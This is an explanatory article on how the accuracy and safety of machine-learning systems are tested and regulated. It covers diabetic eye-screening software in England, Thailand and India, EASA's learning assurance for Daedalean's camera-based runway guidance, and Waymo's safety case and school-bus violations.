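| Vendor | No referable disease | Referable disease | White, referable | Black, referable | South Asian, referable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 69.5% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Eyenuk | 39.8% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| EyeCheckup | 60.1% | 95.8% | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% |
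| Evolucare | 25.5% | 89.8% | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Artelus | 44.0% | 87.2% | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| Remidio | 19.1% | 87.0% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| MONA | 13.5% | 84.2% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| Retmarker | 24.6% | 83.7% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% |

England expects its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. Only Remidio meets both standards. Low specificity matters less if, as Rudnicka and colleagues have in mind, the software clears low-risk patients and people grade the rest. A false alarm then gives a grader extra work rather than sending a patient to hospital. But false alarms still reduce the amount of grading saved. MONA would remove 77% of visits from the graders' queue, and NEC only 26%.

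Most of the missed cases were mild retinopathy with a damaged macula. Sensitivity was at least 96.7% for moderate to severe retinopathy and at least 95.8% for proliferative disease. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products matched or beat the first human grader on these serious stages, but they compare the software's flag for any sign of disease with the human decision to refer. The first human graders referred 95.8% of proliferative cases but saw some retinopathy in 98.4%. Only three of the eight products reached 98.4%. However, the comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their grades helped determine the reference standard.

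The paper reports no systematic bias by ethnicity, and for the serious stages, each product's results typically differed by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. The gaps were larger across all referable disease, where Artelus and Retmarker each found about seven percentage points more of the cases in White patients than in Black patients. Among patients without referable disease, Artelus flagged 54% of White patients and 38% of Black patients, so it seems to flag White patients more readily whether or not they have the disease. Age made a bigger difference for some products. MONA found 90% of referable cases in patients under 30 and 76% in those aged 75 or over, who more often have cataracts.

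The products also differed in how they handled poor images. The headline figures leave out about 5,600 visits that human graders judged ungradable. The paper's other figures imply that Eyenuk flagged about 96% of these and MONA only a little over a third, so MONA would often have given the all-clear to a patient whose retina could not be seen properly.

England does not yet routinely use any of this software. The Ophthalmologist's *Keeping an Eye on Diabetes* reported in April 2026 that Scotland had used a rule-based program since 2011, while the rest of the UK still relied only on human graders.

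### Clinics in Thailand and India

An archive contains only the pictures that a programme managed to take. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use Google's grading software in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a result. Google's software could give one in under ten minutes and had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests.

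MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the team found the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. This happened because its developers had set it to refuse poor-quality images, and nurses often worked in bad light, photographing dozens of patients an hour. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said that patients had waited since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

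Rejecting poor images keeps measured accuracy from falling, because the software makes no diagnosis on them that could count as an error. If software rejects a fifth of images and has a sensitivity of 95% on the others, it finds only 76% of cases at the first visit, assuming that disease is equally common in accepted and rejected images. Finding the remaining cases depends on patients returning.

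The software's accuracy held up in a later study. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with specialists checking every image for safety. The software found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and specificity was nearly equal. It referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) reports that the same software had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe or proliferative retinopathy in Indian clinics. Google says the software has now supported more than 600,000 screenings.

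Other products did less well in India. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%. The product with the best specificity found only 68% of cases.

### Why accuracy differs between clinics

These differences are examples of distribution shift. The images may change because a new camera has a different field of view, sharpness or colour balance, or because a dim room or a small pupil leaves less detail to analyse. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (2024) used images taken with a handheld camera from 156 patients and reported sensitivities from 13% to 97% across products. Products also differed widely on the English programme's approved cameras, so the handheld camera cannot fully explain that range.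 Still, a good result on one camera is weak evidence of how a product will perform on another.

A different mix of patients can also change the measured sensitivity, even if the software's performance on each stage of disease stays the same. In the English study, MONA detected 79.9% of cases with mild retinopathy and a damaged macula, and about 98% of more serious ones. The milder cases made up 76% of all referable disease, so its overall sensitivity was 84.2%, just below England's 85% standard. In a clinic where they made up half, the same software would have a sensitivity of about 89% and meet the standard.

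As with police alerts, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common the target is. If p is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, then the share of correct flags, called the positive predictive value, is

sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

The table applies IDx-DR's trial results, 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, to 10,000 patients.

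| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags correct | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 2,093 | 707 | 75% | 307 |
| 10% | 872 | 837 | 51% | 128 |
| 5% | 436 | 884 | 33% | 64 |
| 2% | 174 | 911 | 16% | 26 |

The prevalence in the first row is close to that in the trial, which IDx had raised by recruiting extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. A practice that screens everyone with diabetes every year will probably match a row further down the table, because earlier screening rounds have found many of the cases. Its specialists may see mostly healthy people and conclude that the software has deteriorated, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

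Before relying on the software, a clinic can easily check for these shifts by running it on a few hundred of its own recent patients, including those with bad pictures, and recording the share flagged and the share rejected. Measuring sensitivity takes longer because the sample must include enough patients with the disease.

### Planning changes in advance

The makers also change their software, and the English results cover only particular versions, such as EyeArt 3.0.0 from Eyenuk. In the United States, a maker normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software that the maker could improve every few months. Since the end of 2022, US law has let FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long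 as it follows the plan.

Under FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled software, a maker's plan for changes should have three parts. The first describes each planned change precisely enough for a reviewer to judge it. The second is a protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers the data, any retraining, the pass criteria, and how the maker will release the update and tell users. The third is an impact assessment, which compares the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

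A maker whose eye software is authorised for use with one desktop camera might want to add others. The maker's description of the change might limit it to desktop cameras with a 45-degree field of view and a minimum resolution, used on the same kinds of patients for the same diagnosis. A plan to also detect glaucoma would not qualify, because it would change what the device is for.

For the protocol, the maker could have ordinary clinic staff photograph each patient with both cameras on the same day, and have an independent reading centre supply the right answers. It might require that sensitivity fall by no more than five percentage points. If the two cameras lead to different results in 6% of diseased patients but are equally good on average, the number of diseased patients needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

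(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.06 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 188.

If a quarter of the patients have the disease, the maker must photograph about 750 people, nearly as many as in the original IDx-DR trial. The test also needs limits on false alarms and rejected pictures. Without them, a camera could meet the sensitivity requirement even if a fifth of patients got no result.

The impact assessment might identify a risk that the new camera renders red differently and hides small bleeds. Retraining on the new camera's pictures could fix this but make the software worse with the old camera, so the protocol should also require repeating the old camera's test. If the software fails with the new camera, the maker has to drop the change or go back to FDA. It cannot relax the pass criteria and release the update.

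A plan of this kind covers changes that the maker foresees and controls, but not changes at a clinic, such as moving the camera to a darker room or starting to see older patients.

### Recalls and monitoring

Recalls give some idea of how often devices go wrong. In the United States, a recall can be a correction such as a software fix, so the device may stay in the hospital. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, covers 950 devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that some testing before sale was too weak.

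The other 94% of devices have not necessarily worked well, because a recall requires someone to notice a problem, and a patient whom eye software wrongly clears goes home until the next screening. Few makers have committed publicly to looking for such errors. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. Only 9% of the summaries included a prospective study for monitoring after sale, and only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. Makers may do monitoring that the summaries leave out, but buyers cannot count on it. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) warns that clearance does not guarantee that a system is ready for real clinics.

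Eye screening programmes could monitor the software themselves, using the checks they already apply to human graders. In north-east London, a second grader rechecks 10% of the visits that the first grader found free of disease. If MONA had done the first grading there in 2021 and 2022, it would have cleared about 152,000 gradable visits. Regrading a tenth of them would have uncovered roughly 390 missed referable cases, easily enough to detect a fall in sensitivity. Only about 12 of those cases would have been moderate to severe or proliferative retinopathy, so a rise in the most dangerous errors would take much longer to detect.

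## Landing guidance by camera and the European aviation regulator's learning assurance

Aviation regulators want evidence about dangerous errors before equipment goes into service, whereas eye clinics can look for missed cases after they start using screening software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to neural networks "learning assurance". It developed much of this approach in joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes flight software, and published a report on the first project in 2020.

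The running example in that project was a system that finds a runway in a camera image and guides an aircraft towards it. Daedalean later took the system through most of the process in a year-long project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. Daedalean built and tested the system and wrote the report, so the evidence is mostly first-party, although FAA staff observed the test flights.

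### From picture to position

A camera under the wing takes six pictures a second. A neural network called the detector finds the runway, and ordinary software crops the picture to it and resizes the crop to 128 × 128 pixels. A second network, the runway extractor, produces six numbers that describe how the runway appears, such as the angle between its sides and the point where they would meet.

Ordinary software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position relative to the runway. It looks up the runway's width in a database, because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one farther away. A filter then smooths the results from successive pictures.

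The operational design domain covers the approach from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway. The runway must have a hard surface and visible markings, the sun must be more than 5° above the horizon, and visibility must be at least 4 km. The domain also limits how steeply the aircraft descends and how far it strays to one side.

### Why a trained network breaks the trace

Engineers usually draw the development of aviation software as a V. On the left side, they break requirements for the whole aircraft into requirements for each system and then for its software, until these are detailed enough to write code from. On the right side, they test the code, then the system, then the aircraft, each against the requirements at the same level.

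The software standard DO-178C requires a trace between these levels, from each requirement to code and tests, and from each piece of code back to a requirement. Testers also measure which code their tests have run. Developers must justify or remove any code that no requirement explains, because it might do something nobody intended. The amount of evidence required depends on the harm a failure could cause, on a scale from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for those with no effect on safety.

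The runway extractor has four networks with about 2.25 million weights each. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies and adds these weights to a requirement, such as finishing a calculation in under 5 milliseconds, but they can't trace a particular weight's being 0.31 rather than 0.32 to any requirement. Measuring code coverage doesn't help either, because processing a single picture runs almost all of the network's code.

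Balduzzi and colleagues therefore divide the requirements into two groups. Requirements for the software that runs the network follow the usual process. The rest describe the pictures the network must handle, including their brightness, contrast and distance from the runway, and determine what data the developers collect. Developers can then trace a requirement to a set of pictures and from there to a trained model. Daedalean permanently keeps every recording, set of labels and model. It stores each with its own digital fingerprint and those of the files used to make it, so an auditor can follow a model back to its source pictures.

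### The V becomes a W

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of learning assurance as a W-shaped diagram. It starts at the top left with the requirements for the system and then for its learned component. The developers collect the data and choose the network type, training method and performance targets along the first downward stroke, then train the model at the first low point.

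The line then rises to the middle peak, where the developers test the trained model on data they held back. It falls again as they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer. On the last upward stroke, they test the converted model, review how they used the data, and check the component and then the whole system against the requirements.

Developers can go back a step, for example to collect more pictures if the model performs poorly. They then have to check that the change has not invalidated later evidence, for instance by letting test pictures into the training data.

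### Collecting the right pictures

The data must be complete and representative. Complete data covers all the conditions in the operational design domain, and representative data also contains them in roughly the proportions the system will meet in use. A collection with one foggy picture for every thousand clear ones might be representative but too small to show how the system performs in fog.

Daedalean used more than 200,000 real pictures from 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Marking the runway took a trained person about 20 seconds per picture, or more than 1,100 hours in all. A separate annotation team produced the labels in batches. Members of the development team inspected a sample of each batch and could accept or reject the batch but not correct it. Daedalean also generated about 30,000 synthetic pictures, whose correct labels it knew exactly.

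To measure completeness, Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of each of three position measurements into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 combinations. About 700 of these contained at least one picture. Most of the missing combinations were approaches that are dangerous to fly, such as steep ones from far to one side. The collection also needed more pictures of bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres, and the researchers conclude that it was not complete enough.

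This check becomes much harder with more measurements. Ten measurements with ten intervals each give 10 billion combinations, and 200,000 pictures could cover at most 0.002% of them. Developers therefore have to decide which conditions matter in combination, and they may leave out one they did not think of. Balduzzi and colleagues did not test whether the data was representative, which would require estimating how often each condition occurs in operation.

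### Training and testing the model

Under learning assurance, developers set performance targets before training. They adjust the model's weights using training pictures, compare candidate models on validation pictures, and keep a separate test set for the chosen model. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate why validation is needed with four attempts to train the detector. In the first, the error on training pictures kept falling while the error on validation pictures rose, because the network was memorising the training pictures. The fourth met the target on both sets.

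Daedalean did not collect a test set because the system was still in development. It used validation images instead, and the results are probably too optimistic because the team had also used these images to choose the model.

The table gives results for the runway extractor after 275 rounds of training. The error is in the distance in the image from the near end of the runway to the point where its sides would meet if extended. The network also estimates its own uncertainty. If these estimates are right, about 68% of errors should fall within one reported standard deviation.

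| Validation pictures | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of pictures (pixels) | Errors within one reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures from flights used in training | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Separate landings at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Separate landings in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Separate landings at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
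| Runways not used in training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error was about 11 times as large on new runways as on random pictures from familiar flights. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of the runways in its training data. The network also greatly underestimated its uncertainty on the new runways.

The random pictures are a weak test because some of them were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training picture. In the 2021 NASA presentation *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat warns that this problem leads to large overconfidence in a network's accuracy. To address it, NASA divided videos into blocks, used different blocks for training and testing, and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks. This separates the frames in time, but a test on new runways also needs pictures from different places.

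Under learning assurance, developers are also expected to look for the causes of errors. Daedalean blurred parts of the pictures to see what the network relied on. Blurring the runway usually increased the errors much more than blurring the background, which suggests that the network had learned to use the runway. One of the worst apparent errors turned out to be a correct answer checked against a mistaken human label.

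### Moving the model to the aircraft

Developers train networks on large computers but need them to run quickly on smaller ones. They may remove some weights or store them with fewer digits, and the new hardware may calculate differently. These changes can alter the output, so Cima and colleagues require developers to show that the model's performance is preserved after conversion. The simplest way is to run the converted model on the same data sets again.

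The last step specific to learning assurance is an independent review of the data and training. Reviewers check that nobody used the test set during development, that the data matches the requirements and that the developers have accounted for differences between the two computers. The reviewers can be a separate team within the same company rather than a third party.

The finished network does not learn during flight and changes only when its maker releases a new version. Brat quotes an objective from EASA's 2021 guidance, which is to assess the safety of any change to a system with a learned component. Under the guidance, makers should also keep assessing safety with data from operation, which could reveal changes in the surroundings, such as new runway markings.

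In March 2021, Daedalean tested a prototype in a Cessna 182 in Florida with two FAA staff on board. The prototype ran on development hardware, so the flights tested the guidance but not the final installation. Over two flights and 18 approaches, it generally gave good guidance on familiar runways. On one runway it had never seen, it worked on two of four approaches. On the other two, it detected a parallel runway first and gave no guidance.

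The system also briefly identified a river with two bridges as a runway. On another approach, its estimates of distance and height were wrong because the database had the wrong runway width. FAA pilots reported that in the evening they could see a runway the system did not detect, though by the final landing the light was outside the system's stated limits.

### How large a test set has to be

A test set gives only an estimate of a network's error rate, but its size determines how far off the estimate is likely to be. Suppose each picture scores 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is acceptable. For N independent pictures, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more with a probability of at most

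2 × e^(−2Nε²).

To keep this probability at or below δ, the tester needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is about 18,400. A tester who measures an error rate of 3% on that many pictures can be 95% confident that the true rate is between 2% and 4%. The 3/n rule needs far fewer trials but applies only when there are no failures, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies with any number of failures. Reducing ε by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many pictures.

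The formula assumes that the developers fixed the model before looking at the test results. If they test 100 finished models and choose the best, they must allow for the chance that any of the 100 results is misleading. They do this by replacing 2/δ with 200/δ, which raises the number of pictures to about 41,500. If they keep adjusting a model in response to its test results, the formula no longer applies, because the test set has become part of the training data.

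The pictures must also be independent and come from the conditions the system will meet. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that a million test pictures would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view and six weeks of labelling by 20 people. At about 90 seconds per approach, those 46 hours cover only around 1,850 approaches. A million independent pictures would give an ε of about 0.14 percentage points, but ε could be as large as 3.2 percentage points if all the pictures from an approach tended to be right or wrong together.

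Balduzzi and colleagues use a different bound, which assumes that the network's errors are normally distributed. They apply it to a hypothetical test of a million pictures, using averages from the validation set and leaving out a runway where the errors were consistently biased. The calculation illustrates the method but does not show how reliable the system is. They also find that the errors depart from a normal distribution mainly at the extremes, where they are most likely to be dangerous.

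Even a well-designed test of this size would fall far short of showing that a system meets aviation's strictest targets. Regulators expect catastrophic failures on large airliners to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, though the targets for small aircraft are less strict. Showing that a system meets the airliner target by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure. At six pictures a second, a network that gets 1% of pictures wrong would make about 216 errors an hour, so the rest of the aircraft has to stop most of them from becoming accidents.

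### Redundancy and monitors

Limiting what the system is allowed to do can reduce the risk. Balduzzi and colleagues classify unnoticed wrong guidance as a major failure if the system only advises a pilot who can see the runway, because the pilot should see the error and correct it. They classify it as catastrophic if the same system lands the aircraft by itself, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. The guidance function then requires development assurance level A instead of C, even though the network is the same.

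Engineers can also add a separate source of guidance. If two independent systems each give wrong guidance once in 10,000 hours, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of each system's errors have a cause that also affects the other, they will fail together about once in a million hours. Removing the shared causes then helps more than reducing each system's own errors.

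The four networks in the runway extractor share many of these causes because they have the same design and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights. Averaging their outputs can improve accuracy, and disagreement between them is a useful warning. But if the training data contains no desert runways, all four may misread one in the same way. Balduzzi and colleagues recognise that a full safety assessment would need to justify the assumption that the networks fail differently.

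Similarly, the filter can remove errors that vary randomly from one picture to the next, but not an error that lasts for the whole approach, such as the one caused by the wrong runway width. Satellite navigation would provide a more independent check on the camera, but it could share some errors if it relied on the same runway database.

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the conditions behind the safety evidence still hold. In Daedalean's design, ordinary software can reject pictures that are too dark, blurred or low in contrast. It can also use a rough position from another system to check that the aircraft is within the operational design domain. For problems that these rules miss, another monitor rejects a picture if the four networks' combined uncertainty is too high.

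Daedalean tested the uncertainty monitor on real runway pictures and on objects that the detector had mistaken for runways during flights. At the chosen threshold, the monitor scored above 96% on both precision and recall, but the false detections were of a kind the developers had already seen. The results on new runways are a reason for caution, because a monitor that relies on the network's confidence can miss errors the network makes with high confidence. Daedalean had not finished the monitor by the time of the Florida flights and had switched it off.

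A monitor also needs a safe alternative to switch to. A pilot can ignore bad guidance and land by eye, but an autonomous aircraft needs another way to land, or enough time to climb away and try again. Frequent false alarms would make the system less useful and might lead pilots to ignore its warnings.

### What a formal proof covers

A test covers only the pictures in the test set, whereas formal verification can prove a property of every possible input in a defined range. For example, a proof might show that if every pixel in a particular picture changes by no more than 1% of its range, the network's estimate of an angle changes by less than half a degree. There are far too many possible pictures within those limits to test one by one.

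Such proofs are possible because a neural network consists of simple operations. In many networks, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If a neuron calculates 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation through every layer gives guaranteed limits for the final output.

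These limits are often too wide to be useful, because the method ignores how values depend on one another. For example, it would give a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for a − a, which is always zero. More exact methods treat positive and negative totals for each neuron as separate cases. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If the range of inputs is small, few neurons switch between the two cases, so verification tools can quickly rule out most combinations.

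In 2017, researchers proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. An input can be a distance or speed, so engineers can write a useful requirement in terms of the inputs, such as what the network should advise when another aircraft is far away. Later tools have verified some image networks with millions of weights, but usually only for pixel changes of around 1% or less. The runway extractor takes 49,152 numbers as input, and no one can write down which combinations of them show a runway.

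Brat describes a NASA tool, Prophecy, that looks for requirements a network already seems to meet. The tool proposes a region of inputs and a property of the output, then tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output with that property. Engineers still have to decide whether the property is the one they want and whether the region includes the situations that matter.

A network's answer can be provably stable and still be wrong. If the network misreads a picture of a desert runway, a proof might only show that it misreads slightly altered versions in the same way. Moving the aircraft by a few metres can change many pixels by far more than 1%, even when the view looks almost the same to a pilot. Formal verification can rule out some sudden changes in a network's output, but it cannot replace tests on new runways.

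### The rules so far

EASA has published detailed guidance but is still writing the rules that will give it legal force. It published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The concept paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which EASA describes as taking decisions automatically under human oversight. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but applicants can use it to prepare for certification.

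EASA followed the concept paper with a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which would turn the paper's approach into general guidance for aviation and align it with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA allowed three months for comments and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general guidance to each area of aviation. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, in areas from aircraft design to airports and air traffic control.

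EASA (2026) also proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. It would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with a person supervising remotely or with no one involved. A camera system that lands an aircraft by itself could be classed as Level 3.

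The aviation industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would give makers an agreed process for developing learned components, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected the joint committee to publish it by the end of 2022, but EASA still described it as unfinished in Issue 02.

Daedalean's FAA project was research and did not lead to certification. The company later applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. The application covers a camera system that detects other aircraft and gives landing guidance. Daedalean describes the certification as in progress in an undated Future Transport News article, *Daedalean the vision of the future AI enhanced cockpit*.

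EASA has deferred guidance on language models. Issue 02 groups them with hybrid AI, which combines different techniques, and excludes them for now. The 2025 proposal also leaves hybrid and generative AI to a future extension. EASA's announcement of Issue 03 does not list language models among the additions.

Learning assurance in its present form would be difficult to apply to a language model. Developers of the runway system can define its inputs by distance, angle and light, then collect pictures to match, but the questions a pilot might ask a language model have no comparable limits. An avionics company that builds on a foundation model may also have no access to the training data, so it could not trace the model to that data or check that the test questions were absent from it.

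## Driverless cars and Waymo's safety case

Driverless cars undergo less outside checking before use than aircraft equipment does. In the United States, vehicle makers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, although California also requires a permit to run cars without a driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars. It operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

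Waymo uses a safety case to explain how it decides that its cars are ready for public roads. It published its method in 2023, and in November 2025 it announced that an outside firm had audited its safety case programme. Since then, its cars have driven over 100 million more miles, and regulators have investigated several kinds of failure.

### A small safety case for school buses

A safety case begins with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, each supported by evidence. The argument also relies on assumptions, which are statements it does not prove. A good safety case records and addresses counter-evidence, which is anything that makes the claim less likely to be true.

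Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. An invented safety case for this duty, much simpler than a real one, might claim that on school days in Austin, a car running software version 1 illegally passes a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters.

In this argument, a violation can happen in three ways: the car may fail to recognise the signals, stop but move off too soon, or ask a remote worker for help and get a wrong answer. The claim holds if the rates of these failures add up to no more than 10 in 100,000.

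| Smaller claim | Failures allowed per 100,000 encounters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus's signals | 4 | 75,000 independent recordings of stopped buses, with no misses |
| The car stays stopped until the signals end | 3 | 100,000 simulated stops, with no early starts |
| Remote workers do not wrongly send the car on | 3 | Requests for help in 1% of encounters, and 1,000 test questions with no wrong answers |

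The 3/n rule gives the number of tests. In the last row, 1,000 correct answers put the error rate below 0.3%, and 0.3% of 1% is 3 in 100,000. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. A reviewer who wanted 95% confidence in the whole claim would ask for more tests.

The argument assumes that simulated buses behave like real ones and that the recordings include Austin's wide roads, low morning sun and buses half hidden by lorries. It also assumes that remote workers answer as accurately during a busy morning as in a test. The company can monitor some of these assumptions. For example, if cars start sending help requests in 5% of encounters, the third limit no longer follows from the evidence.

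Suppose that cameras on the buses record 19 violations. At the limit of one in 10,000, that many would be expected if the cars had met about 190,000 stopped buses. If they had met only 20,000, the rate would be nearly ten times the limit, and the claim would be false even if the test results were good. The company would have to find out which smaller claim or assumption had failed. Until it fixed the fault, it could narrow the claim by keeping its cars away from schools when buses are running.

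### What TÜV SÜD audited

The auditor was TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. According to Waymo, it spent several months on two audits, one of the safety case programme and the other of remote assistance, in which human agents respond when a car's software requests help interpreting its surroundings. The software stays in control of the car and does not rely solely on the agent's response. Waymo calls the work "a fundamental part of our safety strategy", so it appears to have commissioned the audits voluntarily.

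For the safety case programme, TÜV SÜD read Waymo's policies on how staff write claims, identify evidence and manage the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. It concluded that the programme followed all the guidance on assessing safety cases in a best-practice document from AVSC, an industry consortium, and met the requirements of ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. For remote assistance, it reviewed training and working practices, visited the site for several days, and compared its findings with another AVSC document.

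These were third-party audits of management and process, in the terms used for the bicycle helmet. TÜV SÜD checked whether Waymo had a sound procedure for supporting a claim such as the one about school buses. Waymo's announcement describes no driving tests or measurements of how often remote agents give wrong answers. An auditor could approve the procedure for choosing evidence without knowing whether a particular car will stop for a particular bus.

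This type of audit is still useful, because a company without a procedure for recording counter-evidence could easily overlook the 19 violations. But the audit's conclusion is about the company's methods, and members of the public who read that an outside body has audited a "safety case" may think it is about the cars.

### The school buses in Austin

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 2,000 Waymo cars. According to Claims Journal (2025), the agency acted on a media report of a car that failed to stay stopped for a school bus. The Austin school district then documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and drove on while a student was crossing the street.

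NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during school bus pickup and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. "Holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better," its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times.

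Waymo said it had finished installing the corrected software by mid-November, before it filed the recall. But the school district counted five violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News.

Another violation, on 12 January 2026, involved remote assistance. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in clear daylight. The car sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This was illegal, though no worse than the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, as five human drivers also passed the bus.

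One wrong answer from an agent does not show that TÜV SÜD was mistaken about the remote assistance programme, because trained agents who follow good procedures still make some errors. But the audit did not establish how many errors they make, and the bus claim depends on that number. The incident also shows why the safety case has to cover the agents, because the software stopped correctly but then broke the law after an agent gave it the wrong answer.

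In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo had reported the fix as complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of the period, and police do not cite every violation.

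### A power cut and a collision with a child

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission, which regulates its passenger service, that these requests had caused few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than agents could answer them, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

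Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops did not involve dark traffic lights and that it knows of only two cars that emergency workers had to move. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power. The company says the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its new rules.

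Each car's caution made sense on its own but caused trouble when hundreds of cars needed help at once. This problem resembles the shared causes of failure in the runway system. Repeatedly testing one car at one dark intersection would not reveal it, nor would watching agents handle an ordinary day. The safety case would need to state an assumption about how many requests agents can answer and include a test at well above the normal number.

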